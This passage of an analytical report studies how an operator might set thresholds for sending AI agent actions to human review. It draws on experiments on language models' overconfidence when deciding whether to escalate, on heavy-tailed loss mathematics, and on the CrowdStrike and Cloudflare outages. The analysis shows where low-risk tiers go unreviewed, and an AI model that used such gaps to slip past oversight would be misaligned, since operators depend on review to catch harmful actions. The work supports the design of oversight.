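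The researchers then removed the accuracy statement and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). This count includes slight overestimates, and the method assumes that the escalation rate reflects only the model's confidence. Errors on particular types of case can be large even when the average is nearly right. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but the estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one type of loan case and 27 points too high on one type of comment.

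Telling the models that an error was four times as bad as escalating raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating from 65% to 76%, but raised the smaller Qwen model's only from 62% to 64%. When the models also reasoned at greater length before answering, the shares reached 87% and 79%.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on worked examples that took the stated accuracy, calculated the expected cost of an error and compared it with the cost of escalating. Its choices were then almost perfect, even on the film task, which was not in the training data. Without the stated accuracy, its score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as escalation. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. The training had taught it to apply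 the rule but not to estimate its own chance of error, and an agent in ordinary use is rarely given that number.

### What a single error cost hides

The largest cost ratio in the fine-tuning experiment was 50, which requires 98% confidence. Rare disasters require much more. With a $4 review and a $100,000 error, the agent should act only if its confidence is at least

1 − 4/100,000 = 99.996%,

or less than 1 error in 25,000. Tiny errors in confidence then become expensive. An agent that overestimates its confidence by just 0.01 percentage points would act when its true confidence was 99.986%, with an expected loss of $14, to avoid a $4 review.

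The $100,000 is also only the smallest harm in the running example's low tier. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that their model assumes known, fixed costs, while real costs may be uncertain or depend on the context. Chow's original rule was even simpler and counted every error as equally bad. Franc and his co-authors note that later work extended the rule to any loss, keeping its form but replacing the probability of error with expected loss. When the size of the harm varies, the rule therefore uses the mean harm.

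Using a typical harm instead of the mean can reverse the decision. Suppose an action has a 1 in 50,000 chance of doing harm. At the median harm of $174,000, its expected loss is about $3.50, and the company would let it run. At the mean of $500,000, which is twice the break-even harm, its expected loss is $10, and the company should review it. Elkan's note *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) cites his work with Zadrozny on cases like this, where both the probability and the cost vary from case to case and analysts have to estimate both.

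A single error cost also treats every error as harmful, although most of an agent's mistakes may do no damage. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the two by writing expected loss as a product of three factors:

P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity of harm.

The low tier's 1 in 100,000 chance of harm could, for instance, be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent makes a mistake times a 1 in 100 chance that the mistake does harm. With an average severity of $500,000, the expected loss is $5. An operator who left out the chance that a mistake does harm would get $500, and would review or block almost everything.

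The middle factor is also the one that review changes. Srivastava and Sah show that if carrying out a faulty decision always does harm, this factor equals the probability that a faulty decision goes ahead. In their invented example, a lender handles 1,000 loan applications a month, the system fails on 3% of them, and each harm costs $50,000 on average. With almost full automation, 85% of failures do harm, and the expected loss is $1,275 per application. With human review of larger approvals, only 15% do, and the expected loss is $225. The review costs $100,000 a month, or $100 per application, and prevents about 82% of the loss, so it breaks even when the expected loss without review is about $121 per application. The average loss of $1,275 is more than ten times that, but the lender can't tell from an average which applications to review.

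The formula requires that harm follow only from failures and that the failure rate not depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah doubt the second assumption in their own case study of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. Heavy automation may have discouraged careful testing there and so also raised the failure rate. They have not tested the framework on data, and their analysis of this case shows how easily it can go wrong. They divide the $440 million by an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure does harm, and conclude that the release had a 98% chance of failing. This treats the loss from a single event as the firm's expected loss, so the calculation would give 98% whether such releases failed every week or once in a decade.

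## When many low-risk actions carry most of the expected loss

The review rule compares the cost of one review with the expected loss from one action, but a tier's total loss also depends on how many actions it contains. A very large number of low-risk actions can therefore cause more total loss than a small number of dangerous ones. Epidemiologists see this pattern in screening programmes, which also select a few high-risk people and leave everyone else alone.

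### Rose's prevention paradox

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose illustrated the pattern with Down's syndrome in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). The risk rises steeply with the mother's age, but most mothers are young.

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of all cases | Cases per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 16% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 5% | 16% | 3.7 |
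| 40–44 | 0.95% | 11% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 2% | 34.6 |

A baby born to a mother aged 45 or over is about 50 times as likely to have Down's syndrome as one born to a mother under 30. Mothers under 30 still have half of the cases, because they have 78% of all births. A programme that tested only mothers aged 40 and over would test 1% of mothers and miss 87% of cases.

Rose found something similar in heart disease. In a British prevention trial, 2% of the men had both risk factors and signs of a poor blood supply to the heart. Within five years, 22% of these men had a heart attack, compared with 4% of all the men in the trial, but this high-risk group accounted for only 12% of the heart attacks.

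His term "prevention paradox" refers to a consequence of this. A preventive measure can do a population a great deal of good while offering very little to each person who takes part, as seat belts do. (Other writers use the term for the distribution of cases itself.)

Rose counted every case equally, and by that measure the running example doesn't fit his pattern. The high tier produces ten harmful actions a month before review and two after it, while the low tier produces one. The low tier can lose more money only because its one harm is much larger.

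### Comparing the two tiers

Let N be the number of actions in a tier, p the chance that one of them does harm, and μ the mean size of that harm. With L for the low tier and H for the high tier, the low tier loses more when

N_L × p_L × μ_L > (1 − d) × N_H × p_H × μ_H.

Reviewers stop a share d of the harm in the high tier, so its loss is multiplied by 1 − d. In the running example, the high tier's loss would be 1,000 × 1/100 × $20,000 = $200,000 a month without review, and is $40,000 with it. The low tier's loss depends on the tail index.

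| Tail index (α) | Mean harm in the low tier | Low tier's monthly loss | Its share of all loss, before review | Its share after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $150,000 | $150,000 | 43% | 79% |
| 2 | $200,000 | $200,000 | 50% | 83% |
| 1.25 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 71% | 93% |

After review, the low tier carries most of the expected loss in every row, and it would even if there were no tail and every low-tier harm cost exactly the $100,000 minimum. The tier would then lose $100,000 a month, two and a half times the $40,000 that remains in the high tier. Much of the imbalance arises because reviewers stop most of the harmful actions in the high tier. If they stopped 95% of them instead of 80%, the high tier would lose only $10,000 a month, and the low tier's share at α = 2 would rise from 83% to 95%. A rising share in the low tier can therefore mean that review is working well.

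The comparison is much more sensitive to errors on the other side of the inequality. If 1 low-tier action in a million did harm, instead of 1 in 100,000, the low tier's expected loss would be $50,000 at α = 1.25, roughly equal to the high tier's, and $20,000 at α = 2, half the high tier's. An operator will rarely know such a small probability to within a factor of ten.

The imbalance can also be hard to see in monthly records. If low-tier actions cause one harm a month on average, about 37% of months will have none, and every loss recorded in those months will come from a reviewed action. A manager looking at such a month could easily conclude that the high tier carries most of the risk.

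### A large share of the loss does not justify review

A tier can hold most of the remaining loss and still not be worth reviewing. At α = 2, the low tier holds 83% of the remaining loss, but each action in it has an expected loss of only $2, well below the $5 break-even harm. Reviewing all 100,000 actions would cost $400,000 and prevent $160,000 of loss. At α = 3, it would prevent only $120,000. At α = 1.25, the cost and the saving are equal, and with a heavier tail, review saves more than it costs.

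Moving reviewers to the low tier would be worse than adding reviewers there. The company's 1,000 monthly reviews prevent $160,000 of loss in the high tier. At α = 2, the same number of reviews applied to randomly chosen low-tier actions would prevent $1,600, because each would cover only $2 of expected loss.

The average expected loss across the whole tier is enough to decide whether to review it only if the operator can't tell which actions are riskier. With an average of $2, 1,000 actions could have an expected loss of $100 each while the other 99,000 average about $1. Reviewing those 1,000 would cost $4,000 and prevent $80,000 in expected losses. So before deciding that the low tier is too safe to review, the company should check whether a better score could identify its riskier actions.

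For risks spread too thinly to single out, Rose favoured a "population strategy" that lowers everyone's risk a little. He estimated from a long-running American heart study that lowering blood pressure by 10 mm Hg across the population would cut deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. If an automatic safeguard cut the low tier's losses by the same proportion, it would save $60,000 a month at α = 2, so it would be worth having at any price below 60 cents an action, even though a $4 review would not.

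At this scale, even small side effects can outweigh the benefits. Rose cites a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about 1 person in 1,000 each year. Similarly, a safeguard that wrongly blocked 1 in 50 harmless actions worth $50 each would cost $1 per action, more than the 60 cents it saved.

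### Where the extreme harms begin

Expected loss measures average damage. An operator worried about bankruptcy may care more about which actions cause the very largest harms, and these can be quite different from the actions that carry most of the expected loss.

Suppose that the harm an action does is its predicted size S multiplied by an error W, so that

X = S × W.

The error W is usually small or zero but occasionally enormous, with a Pareto tail of index α. An action with predicted size s causes a harm above x only if W exceeds x/s. For large w, the chance that W exceeds w is proportional to w^(−α), so the chance that W exceeds x/s is s^α times the chance that it exceeds x. Doubling the predicted size therefore makes an extreme harm 2^α times as likely, which is four times at α = 2 but only twice at α = 1.

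Each action thus contributes to the extreme harms in proportion to S^α. As x grows, the share of harms above x that come from actions with predicted sizes below a threshold t tends to

E[S^α; S < t] / E[S^α].

The denominator is the average of S^α over all actions. The numerator is the same average, except that actions at or above the threshold count as zero.

Breiman's lemma extends this calculation to errors that only approximate a Pareto law in the tail. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* traces the result to Breiman (1965). As *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) sets out, a standard version requires that S and W be independent and non-negative, that W have a regularly varying tail (one that behaves like a power law at large sizes, apart from slow drifts), and that the average of S^(α+ε) be finite for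 some small positive ε. Then, for large x,

P(S × W > x) ≈ E[S^α] × P(W > x).

The proof fixes the value of the lighter-tailed factor, calculates the probability that the other is large enough, and averages over the possible values. *Tail indices for AX+B recursion with triangular matrices* (2018) uses the same method to get an upper bound under weaker conditions. Here the lighter-tailed factor is the predicted size, so the average splits at the threshold. Applying the lemma first to all actions, and then with every predicted size at or above t set to zero, gives the numerator and denominator of the fraction.

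The condition on S is rarely a problem in practice, because any score with an upper limit satisfies it. (*Asymptotics of randomly weighted sums without moment conditions of random weights* (2026) extends the lemma to some cases in which even the average of S^α is infinite.)

The table applies the formula to 100,000 low-tier actions with S = 1 and 1,000 high-tier actions with S = 200. The last column assumes that reviewers stop 80% of extreme harms in the high tier, as they do with ordinary harms.

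| Tail index (α) | Low tier's share of extreme harms, before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 1.25 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 71% |

At α = 2, each high-tier action is 40,000 times as likely to cause an extreme harm as a low-tier one, which easily outweighs the low tier's hundredfold advantage in numbers. At α = 1, it is only 200 times as likely. The heavier the tail, the more the sheer number of low-tier actions matters. (Because the mean is infinite at α = 1, S must then stand for a typical size, such as the median among harmful actions, instead of an expected one.)

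These figures favour tiered review more than the running example does. The low tier has 33% of the expected loss before review at any α above 1, but only 12% of extreme harms at α = 1.25, because the score predicts the size of harms. If high-tier actions were 200 times as likely to do harm but no more damaging when they did, the low tier would cause 33% of extreme harms at any tail index. The running example is less favourable still, because its low-tier harms are 25 times as large on average at α = 1.25.

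Published work on Breiman's lemma covers the mathematics of products of random variables and uses such as insurance risk. Applying the lemma to review tiers is this report's own idea. It has no experimental support and depends heavily on S and W being independent, which means that the score is equally likely to be too low by a given large factor at every predicted size.

That fails if the score can predict catastrophes. An operator who knows that deleting a production database could be ruinous will give the action a high score, so fewer extreme harms will come from low-tier actions. If the score identified 90% of the low-tier actions that would otherwise end in extreme harm, and those actions moved to the high tier, the low tier's 12% share at α = 1.25 would fall to 1.2%.

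Dependence can also have the opposite effect. Low scores might go to unfamiliar actions whose dangers nobody has understood, which would give their errors a heavier tail. If the tail index were 1.25 in the low tier and 2 in the high tier, with everything else unchanged, most harms more than about 2,900 times the smallest low-tier harm would come from the low tier, even before review. *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (2024) extends the lemma to certain dependent pairs, but an operator would still have to know how its score and errors are related.

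### Changes released with lighter checks

Software companies with very large networks offer a rough comparison. They test new code thoroughly before releasing it. Changes to configuration, the settings and data that the code reads, are far more frequent and have often been released with lighter checks. They don't match the low tier perfectly, since automatic checks do examine some of them, but the companies did treat them as safer than code changes.

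#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside its customers' computers. *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updating it. New code goes through automated and manual tests, then to the company's own machines, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", which gives the software new attack patterns to look for, went through an automatic validator and then straight to customers.

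On 19 July 2024, one of these content updates crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. At a hearing published as the House Homeland Security Committee's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Representative Eric Swalwell said the update had affected 8.5 million devices and cited an estimate of $5.4 billion in losses from the insurance company Parametrix. That loss estimate is about three times the figure in Henderson and colleagues' data, so the cost of even a famous outage is uncertain.

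Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told the hearing that the company released 10 to 12 such updates every day. In his written statement, *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), he called the process "longstanding" and "routine" and said it had run for a decade without such an incident.

The fault was a small mismatch: a part of the software introduced in February expected 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that nobody noticed because the tests and the first updates let the 21st input match anything, so the software never had to read it. The July update was the first to require a specific value there. The software tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The company said it had trusted the update partly because four earlier updates of the same type had worked.

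If CrowdStrike had released 11 updates a day for ten years, or about 40,000 in total, a single loss of $5.4 billion would average roughly $135,000 per update. This figure is crude because it assumes a constant release rate, rests on one disaster that attracts attention because it happened, and includes customers' losses. But even 1% of it would be $1,350, enough to pay for a careful review if the reviewer had a good chance of finding the fault. CrowdStrike's updates therefore differ from the running example's low tier at α = 2, where the total loss is large but each action's expected loss is too small to justify a review.

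The catch rate is harder to judge. The mismatch had already passed the checks made when the software was built, the release tests and a separate stress test. If a $100 review had only a 1% chance of catching such a fault, its break-even harm would be $10,000. A test that ran each new update inside the real software would probably have been better at catching the mismatch than another person reading the update.

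#### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks on them. Its outage on 18 November 2025 started with a change to database permissions. According to the company's report that day (Cloudflare, 2025), the change caused duplicate rows in the results of a query used to build a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated visitors. The file normally listed about 60 characteristics of web traffic, but the duplicates pushed it past a limit of 200, and the software that routes traffic failed when it read the file. Core traffic took about three hours to return largely to normal, and the company called the outage its worst since 2019.

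Cloudflare generated the file every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, and sent it to its whole network each time. It is hard to say whether the permissions change or the file refresh caused the harm. The permissions change was a single, deliberate act, but to catch the problem there, a reviewer would have needed to know that a query elsewhere relied on the old permissions. A simple check on the file's size would also have exposed the problem, although the refresh was one of many thousands of routine ones. An operator that scored only the permissions change would therefore reach a different conclusion about where its losses begin than one that scored only the refresh.

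The outage of 5 December is a clearer case of misplaced confidence. To protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, Cloudflare was increasing how much of each request its firewall could examine. Cloudflare (2025) reported that engineers released this change gradually, then found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Since the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, they switched it off through a system that updates every server within seconds.

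Cloudflare's engineers had taken care in releasing the change that looked risky, but switching off the tool, which looked harmless, triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic. The engineers had followed their standard procedure for disabling a rule, but nobody had ever used it on a rule of that type.

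Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, identified the ability to change configuration everywhere within seconds as the main thing the two outages shared. New software had to pass several gates, starting with employees' traffic, but configuration changes did not. Cloudflare has since moved most internal configuration changes to gradual release.

#### How much the cases prove

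The three outages show that routine, lightly checked changes can cause extreme losses. We can't estimate from them what share of extreme losses such changes cause, because the outages were chosen for being famous. That would require a company's record of all its serious failures, sorted by the kind of change that triggered them, along with the number of changes of each kind.

Thoroughly checked code also caused outages. CrowdStrike's missing input was a flaw in code that had passed its full release process, and the content update only exposed it. In a later Cloudflare outage, the faulty code had gone through code review and testing. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new clean-up task that was part of the plan to make such outages less likely. It should have removed only the internet addresses customers wanted to withdraw. But its request left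 a value blank, so the system returned every address block that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the task began deleting them all. Engineers stopped it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks, or 25%.

The 2024 and 2025 outages also don't fit the assumption that large errors are independent of anything the operator can see. The particular bugs were hard to predict, but the companies knew that each update would reach all or nearly all of the relevant machines almost at once. If risk scores had included this reach, these changes would have scored high, however ordinary their contents. CrowdStrike would then have had to review 10 to 12 content updates a day, which seems manageable. Cloudflare would have had to review 288 versions a day of one file alone, and each would have been going out of date while it waited.

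## How the best threshold moves with the shape of the tail

Operators rarely have a direct measure of expected loss. More often they build a risk score from how frequently similar actions go wrong and how much harm an ordinary failure does. When harms are heavy-tailed, the average failure does far more harm than an ordinary one. The threshold on such a score therefore has to fall as the tail gets heavier, and it falls very fast as the tail index approaches 1.

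### From the smallest harm to the average

Suppose the company scores each action by multiplying its chance of doing harm by the smallest harm that counts, m. Every low-tier action then scores 1/100,000 × $100,000, or $1. Under the Pareto law, the average harm is α/(α−1) times the smallest, so an action's expected loss is

L = score × α/(α − 1).

Review pays when L is above c/d. Substituting for L and solving for the score gives

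score > (c/d) × (α − 1)/α.

| Tail index (α) | Average harm as a multiple of the smallest | Threshold on the score | Expected loss of a low-tier action | Does reviewing the low tier pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | $3.33 | $1.50 | No |
| 2 | 2 | $2.50 | $2.00 | No |
| 1.5 | 3 | $1.67 | $3.00 | No |
| 1.25 | 5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | Break-even |
| 1.1 | 11 | $0.45 | $11.00 | Yes |

Low-tier actions score $1, so reviewing all of them is worth the cost only if α is below 1.25. The number of harms, the smallest harm and the reviewers are the same in every row.

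The threshold barely changes with α when the tail is light. Lowering α from 3 to 2.9 reduces it by less than 2%, while lowering α from 1.25 to 1.15 reduces it by 35%. Lowering α from 1.25 to 1.11 halves the threshold, as does cutting the cost of a review from $4 to $2. Loss records are consistent with any α from 0.7 to 2, so this company can't use them to decide whether to review its low tier.

Assuming too high an α can also lose a company far more per action than assuming too low an α. A company that assumes α = 3 will let an action with a score of $3 run without review. If α is really 1.1, that action has an expected loss of $33, and skipping the review costs the company $22 on average. If α is really 3 and the company assumes 1.1, it might review an action with a score of $0.50 and waste about $3.40. A needless review can never waste more than the $4 it costs, but 100,000 reviews a month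 that each waste $3.40 would add up to $340,000.

The thresholds depend on which measure of harm goes into the score. A manager asked what a failure costs will probably think of a typical incident, which is closer to the median harm than to the smallest. For a score based on the median, the threshold is $4.20 at α = 3, $1.74 at 1.25 and $0.85 at 1.1. This threshold falls less steeply than one based on the smallest harm because the median rises as the tail gets heavier, but both lead to the same decisions.

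### When the shape makes no difference

If the company knows the mean harm and cares only about expected loss, the tail index doesn't affect the decision. Suppose two kinds of action each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing harm. Harms from the first kind always cost exactly $500,000, while harms from the second follow the Pareto law with a mean of $500,000. Both have an expected loss of $5, so the review rule gives the same decision for both, even though the second kind occasionally produces a loss of $50 million.

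The threshold in the table moves only because the score gives just the smallest harm, so the company needs α to calculate the mean. The company also needs α if it has records of ordinary losses but too few large ones to estimate the mean directly. Otherwise, the shape of the tail matters only if the company considers a loss twice as large more than twice as bad.

### Lognormal harms

The lognormal distribution leads to the same problem by a different formula. If the logarithm of the harm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median harm is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), so

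mean/median = exp(σ²/2).

| σ | 95% of harms are within this factor of the median | Mean/median | Threshold on a score based on the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.6 | $3.03 |
| 2 | 50 | 7.4 | $0.68 |
| 3 | 360 | 90 | $0.06 |

The threshold never reaches zero because a lognormal always has a finite mean. But at σ = 3, only about 7% of harms are at least as large as the mean, and a score based on typical incidents is too low by a factor of 90.

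Whether the company should review its low tier can depend on which of the two distributions it uses. The lognormal that matches the running example's shares of harms above $1 million and above $10 million has a σ of about 2 and a mean of about $311,000. Under this lognormal, a low-tier action has an expected loss of $3.11 instead of $5, so review costs more than it saves.

### When the mean is infinite

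The threshold on the score reaches zero at α = 1, because the mean harm is infinite when α is 1 or lower. Each review then prevents an infinite expected loss, so under the rule, the company would review every action with any chance of such a harm, however much a review cost.

If the company can also block actions, blocking beats reviewing however valuable the action is, because reviewers miss 20% of harmful actions and 20% of an infinite expected loss is still infinite. A company that followed the rule literally would switch the agent off. This case matters in practice because most published estimates of the tail index for bank and cyber losses are below 1.

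In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) suggests a practical test for whether a decision has a best policy. Planners deciding how far from a geological fault to allow buildings might first consider only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then repeat the analysis with ever rarer ones included. If the safe distance levels off, the problem has at most "weak tail dominance", in which rare events matter but a best policy still exists. If the distance keeps growing, the problem has "strong tail dominance", and there is no best policy.

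The same test works on the low tier. The table shows the expected loss of one action when the company ignores harms above a given size.

| Harms included | α = 1.25 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | $3.42 | $6.05 |
| Up to $100 million | $4.11 | $11.92 |
| Up to $1 billion | $4.50 | $21.24 |
| Up to $10 billion | $4.72 | $36.00 |
| All | $5.00 | Infinite |

At α = 1.25, the figure slowly approaches $5. At α = 0.8, it grows without limit, but including harms of up to $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, brings it only to about $250. It becomes infinite only because of harms too large to be possible. A loss cap therefore keeps it finite, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

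### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists have argued about this problem for years. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in a future that climate change might make much poorer. According to his "dismal theorem", this amount has no upper limit under fairly general conditions.

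The theorem, as Millner (2013) explains in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, assumes that people remain risk-averse however poor they become. Formally, if U(c) is the benefit people get from consumption c, their relative risk aversion, η = −cU″(c)/U′(c), stays above zero as c approaches zero. In the usual model, an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η). If η = 2, losing 90% of their consumption makes an extra unit worth 100 times as much to people.

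The next premise is that the logarithm of future consumption, y, has a known average but an unknown spread, s. Before looking at any data, the analyst gives each possible spread a weight proportional to s^(−k), which makes very large spreads unlikely without ruling them out. The analyst then has only a finite number of observations, n, to learn about the spread.

Weitzman also assumes that nobody can set a firm limit on the damage in advance, so consumption could fall arbitrarily close to zero.

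The conclusion follows from averaging over every spread s that the data leave possible. Even if y has a thin tail for any given s, the averaged distribution has a heavy one, and the probability density of very bad outcomes falls only as |y|^(−(n+k)). (A bell curve with an unknown spread, for example, becomes the heavier-tailed Student's t-distribution.) The value of an extra unit of consumption is e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any power law, so the average value of that extra unit is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite for any finite amount of data.

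A company that fits a lognormal to its losses can run into the same difficulty even if it isn't risk-averse. If it doesn't know σ and averages over the possible values as Weitzman does, the logarithm of the harm has a power-law tail and the mean harm is infinite. Choosing a lognormal therefore guarantees a finite mean only if the company treats σ as known or limits how large σ could be.

Weitzman kept the recommended spending finite by setting a floor under consumption. He derived the floor from the "value of a statistical life", the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. With η = 2, the floor is 1% of current consumption if that value is 100 times a person's consumption, and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. He argued that the policy then depends on a number nobody knows how to measure for the collapse of a civilisation. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was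 far more committed to these basic ideas than to the theorem's particular form.

### Which replies hold for a company

Some of the replies dispute that real tails are heavy enough. Nordhaus (2009) argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem's conditions exclude many uncertain situations. In the simplified version he published a year later, the theorem holds only if relative risk aversion is greater than one plus the Pareto exponent for falls in consumption. Nordhaus estimated this exponent from declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was about 4.2 for declines of at least 15%, and about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for those above 70%. At an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show.

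This reply should give a company little reassurance. National economies are large and diversified, and Nordhaus measured falls in their output, which can't exceed 100%. The bank and cyber records are of individual losses, whose mean can be infinite even without risk aversion.

#### Nothing is infinitely bad

A more useful reply is that no outcome is infinitely bad. Nordhaus imagines a killer asteroid that could be deflected for $10 trillion. On the theorem's assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000, but no real society would. Companies also routinely accept small risks of bankruptcy.

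*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for global warming, a heavy-tailed Pareto and a thin-tailed exponential, each set to give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. With no limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption, its expected value is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the Pareto. But if this value stops rising once warming reaches a certain level, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention, for any such level up to nearly 10°C. This is because the exponential gives a 22% chance of warming above 3°C, against 16% for the Pareto, and these moderate outcomes matter more once the weight of extreme ones is limited.

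The owners of a company are in a similar position because they can lose no more than they have invested. Suppose the company in the running example has $10 million in reserves and nothing else to lose. At α = 1.25, the average harm is $500,000, but the owners bear only about $374,000 of it, because customers, creditors and insurers bear whatever exceeds the reserves. If α were 3 and the average harm were still $500,000, the owners would bear nearly all of it, so the heavier tail costs them less.

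Limited liability makes the owners' expected loss finite. At α = 0.8, that loss is $8.56 per action, so they should review the low tier but pay no more than $6.85 per review. At α = 1.25, it is $3.74, and they should leave the low tier unreviewed, even though review would exactly break even on the full $5 loss. The owners' figures are lower because they leave out harm to other people. A company that wants to count that harm has to use the full loss, which its own assets do not cap.

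Weitzman makes a related exception for a risk that affects only a small part of a person's or a society's assets, because this limits how much they can lose. The exception would cover an investor who holds shares in hundreds of companies, but not a founder with everything in one company or an agent that updates software on millions of other people's computers.

Millner prefers a utility function that levels off smoothly near zero consumption to one with an abrupt cut-off. He also cites Chichilnisky's theorem that, when utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable events can't change which of two policies is better. A company deciding what to review can therefore safely ignore some events, but the theorem doesn't establish how rare they have to be. A 1 in 100,000 chance of harm is clearly not rare enough when it is repeated 1.2 million times a year.

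#### Whether review reaches the tail

Nordhaus also objected that the theorem does not include policy. An asteroid impact might be catastrophic enough to dominate any calculation of expected welfare, but if nothing could stop the worst impacts, they should not affect how much people spend. Likewise, if reviewers can recognise a command that would delete one database but not one that would start a chain of failures across a network, the risk of the network failure adds nothing to the value of review. An infinite expected loss justifies unlimited spending on review only if review can stop the harms that make the loss infinite.

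Millner describes how Horowitz and Lange (2009) and Karp (2009) reply that an infinite value for the first unit saved does not mean people should save everything. Once people have guaranteed the future some consumption, further units are worth less, so there is a best amount to save. Millner objects that climate policy can't guarantee anything and only changes the odds. He calculates that if damages rise with the square of temperature and the probability density of extreme warming falls as the inverse square of temperature, expected welfare is infinitely negative unless η is below 1.5.

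Review shares this weakness with climate policy. Stopping 80% of harmful actions makes every size of harm five times rarer but leaves α unchanged, so if the mean harm was infinite before review, it is still infinite afterwards. A company in that position needs to limit how large a single loss can get, which adding reviewers does not do.

### Rules that give large losses extra weight

A company may reasonably treat one loss of $10 million as worse than 100 losses of $100,000. The low tier at α = 1.5 is a good test of how much this matters. Reviewing every action in that tier would cost $4.8 million a year and prevent $2.88 million of expected loss, so under the ordinary rule the company would not review them.

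#### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years. At α = 1.5, the low tier's largest harm of the year exceeds about $11 million in 1 of every 100 years. For a Pareto law, the average of all harms above a given level is α/(α−1) times that level, so the largest harm in those years averages about $34 million. Reviewing the tier reduces this average to about $12 million.

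A company that judged the low tier by this measure alone would pay $4.8 million for review that lowers the measure by $22 million. Review is justified even if the company gives the worst 1% of years only about a tenth of the weight and expected loss the rest.

The choice of 1% is arbitrary, and the measure ignores losses in the other 99 years. It also doesn't help when the mean loss is infinite, because the average loss above any level is then infinite too. Finally, the measure applies to the company's total losses, so whether an action deserves review depends on what else the company is running, and the company can't score each action in isolation.

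#### Frequency–consequence limits

Safety engineers often set a separate limit for each size of accident. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook, gives the usual form, in which the yearly probability of an accident that kills more than n people must not exceed

C/n^b.

C sets the height of the limit, and b sets how steeply it falls. On logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −b. With a slope of −1, which the textbook calls risk neutral, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of −2 they must be 100 times rarer. The usual justification for the steeper line is that the public minds 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 separate deaths in traffic. *Flood risk evaluation* gives the Dutch limit for a single industrial installation as C = 0.001 with a slope of −2, which allows accidents with about 100 deaths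 only once in 10 million years.

A company could set similar limits for harms measured in money. Suppose it tolerates 20 harms a year of $100,000 or more. The table compares the number of harms per year in the low tier at α = 1.5 with the limits for each of the two slopes.

| Size of harm | Without review | With review | Limit, slope −1 | Limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | 12 | 2.4 | 20 | 20 |
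| $1 million or more | 0.38 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.2 |
| $10 million or more | 0.012 | 0.0024 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| $100 million or more | 0.0004 | 0.00008 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

Without review, the low tier meets the limit with a slope of −1 but breaks the steeper limit for harms above about $280,000. Reviewing the whole tier raises that figure to about $6.9 million. A company that applied the steeper limit only to harms of up to $5 million would therefore have to review the whole tier, even though expected loss alone wouldn't justify doing so.

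If the limit applied to harms of every size, no amount of review would be enough to meet it. A Pareto tail is a straight line on these axes, with a slope of −α. Review lowers the line without making it steeper, so when α is below 2, the line still exceeds a limit with a slope of −2 for large enough harms.

The label "risk neutral" is also misleading for heavy tails. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj explains that frequency times consequence is constant along a line with a slope of −1, so a single event carries the same risk at any point on it. But a system whose losses followed the whole line would have a tail index of 1 and an infinite expected loss, and still meet the criterion.

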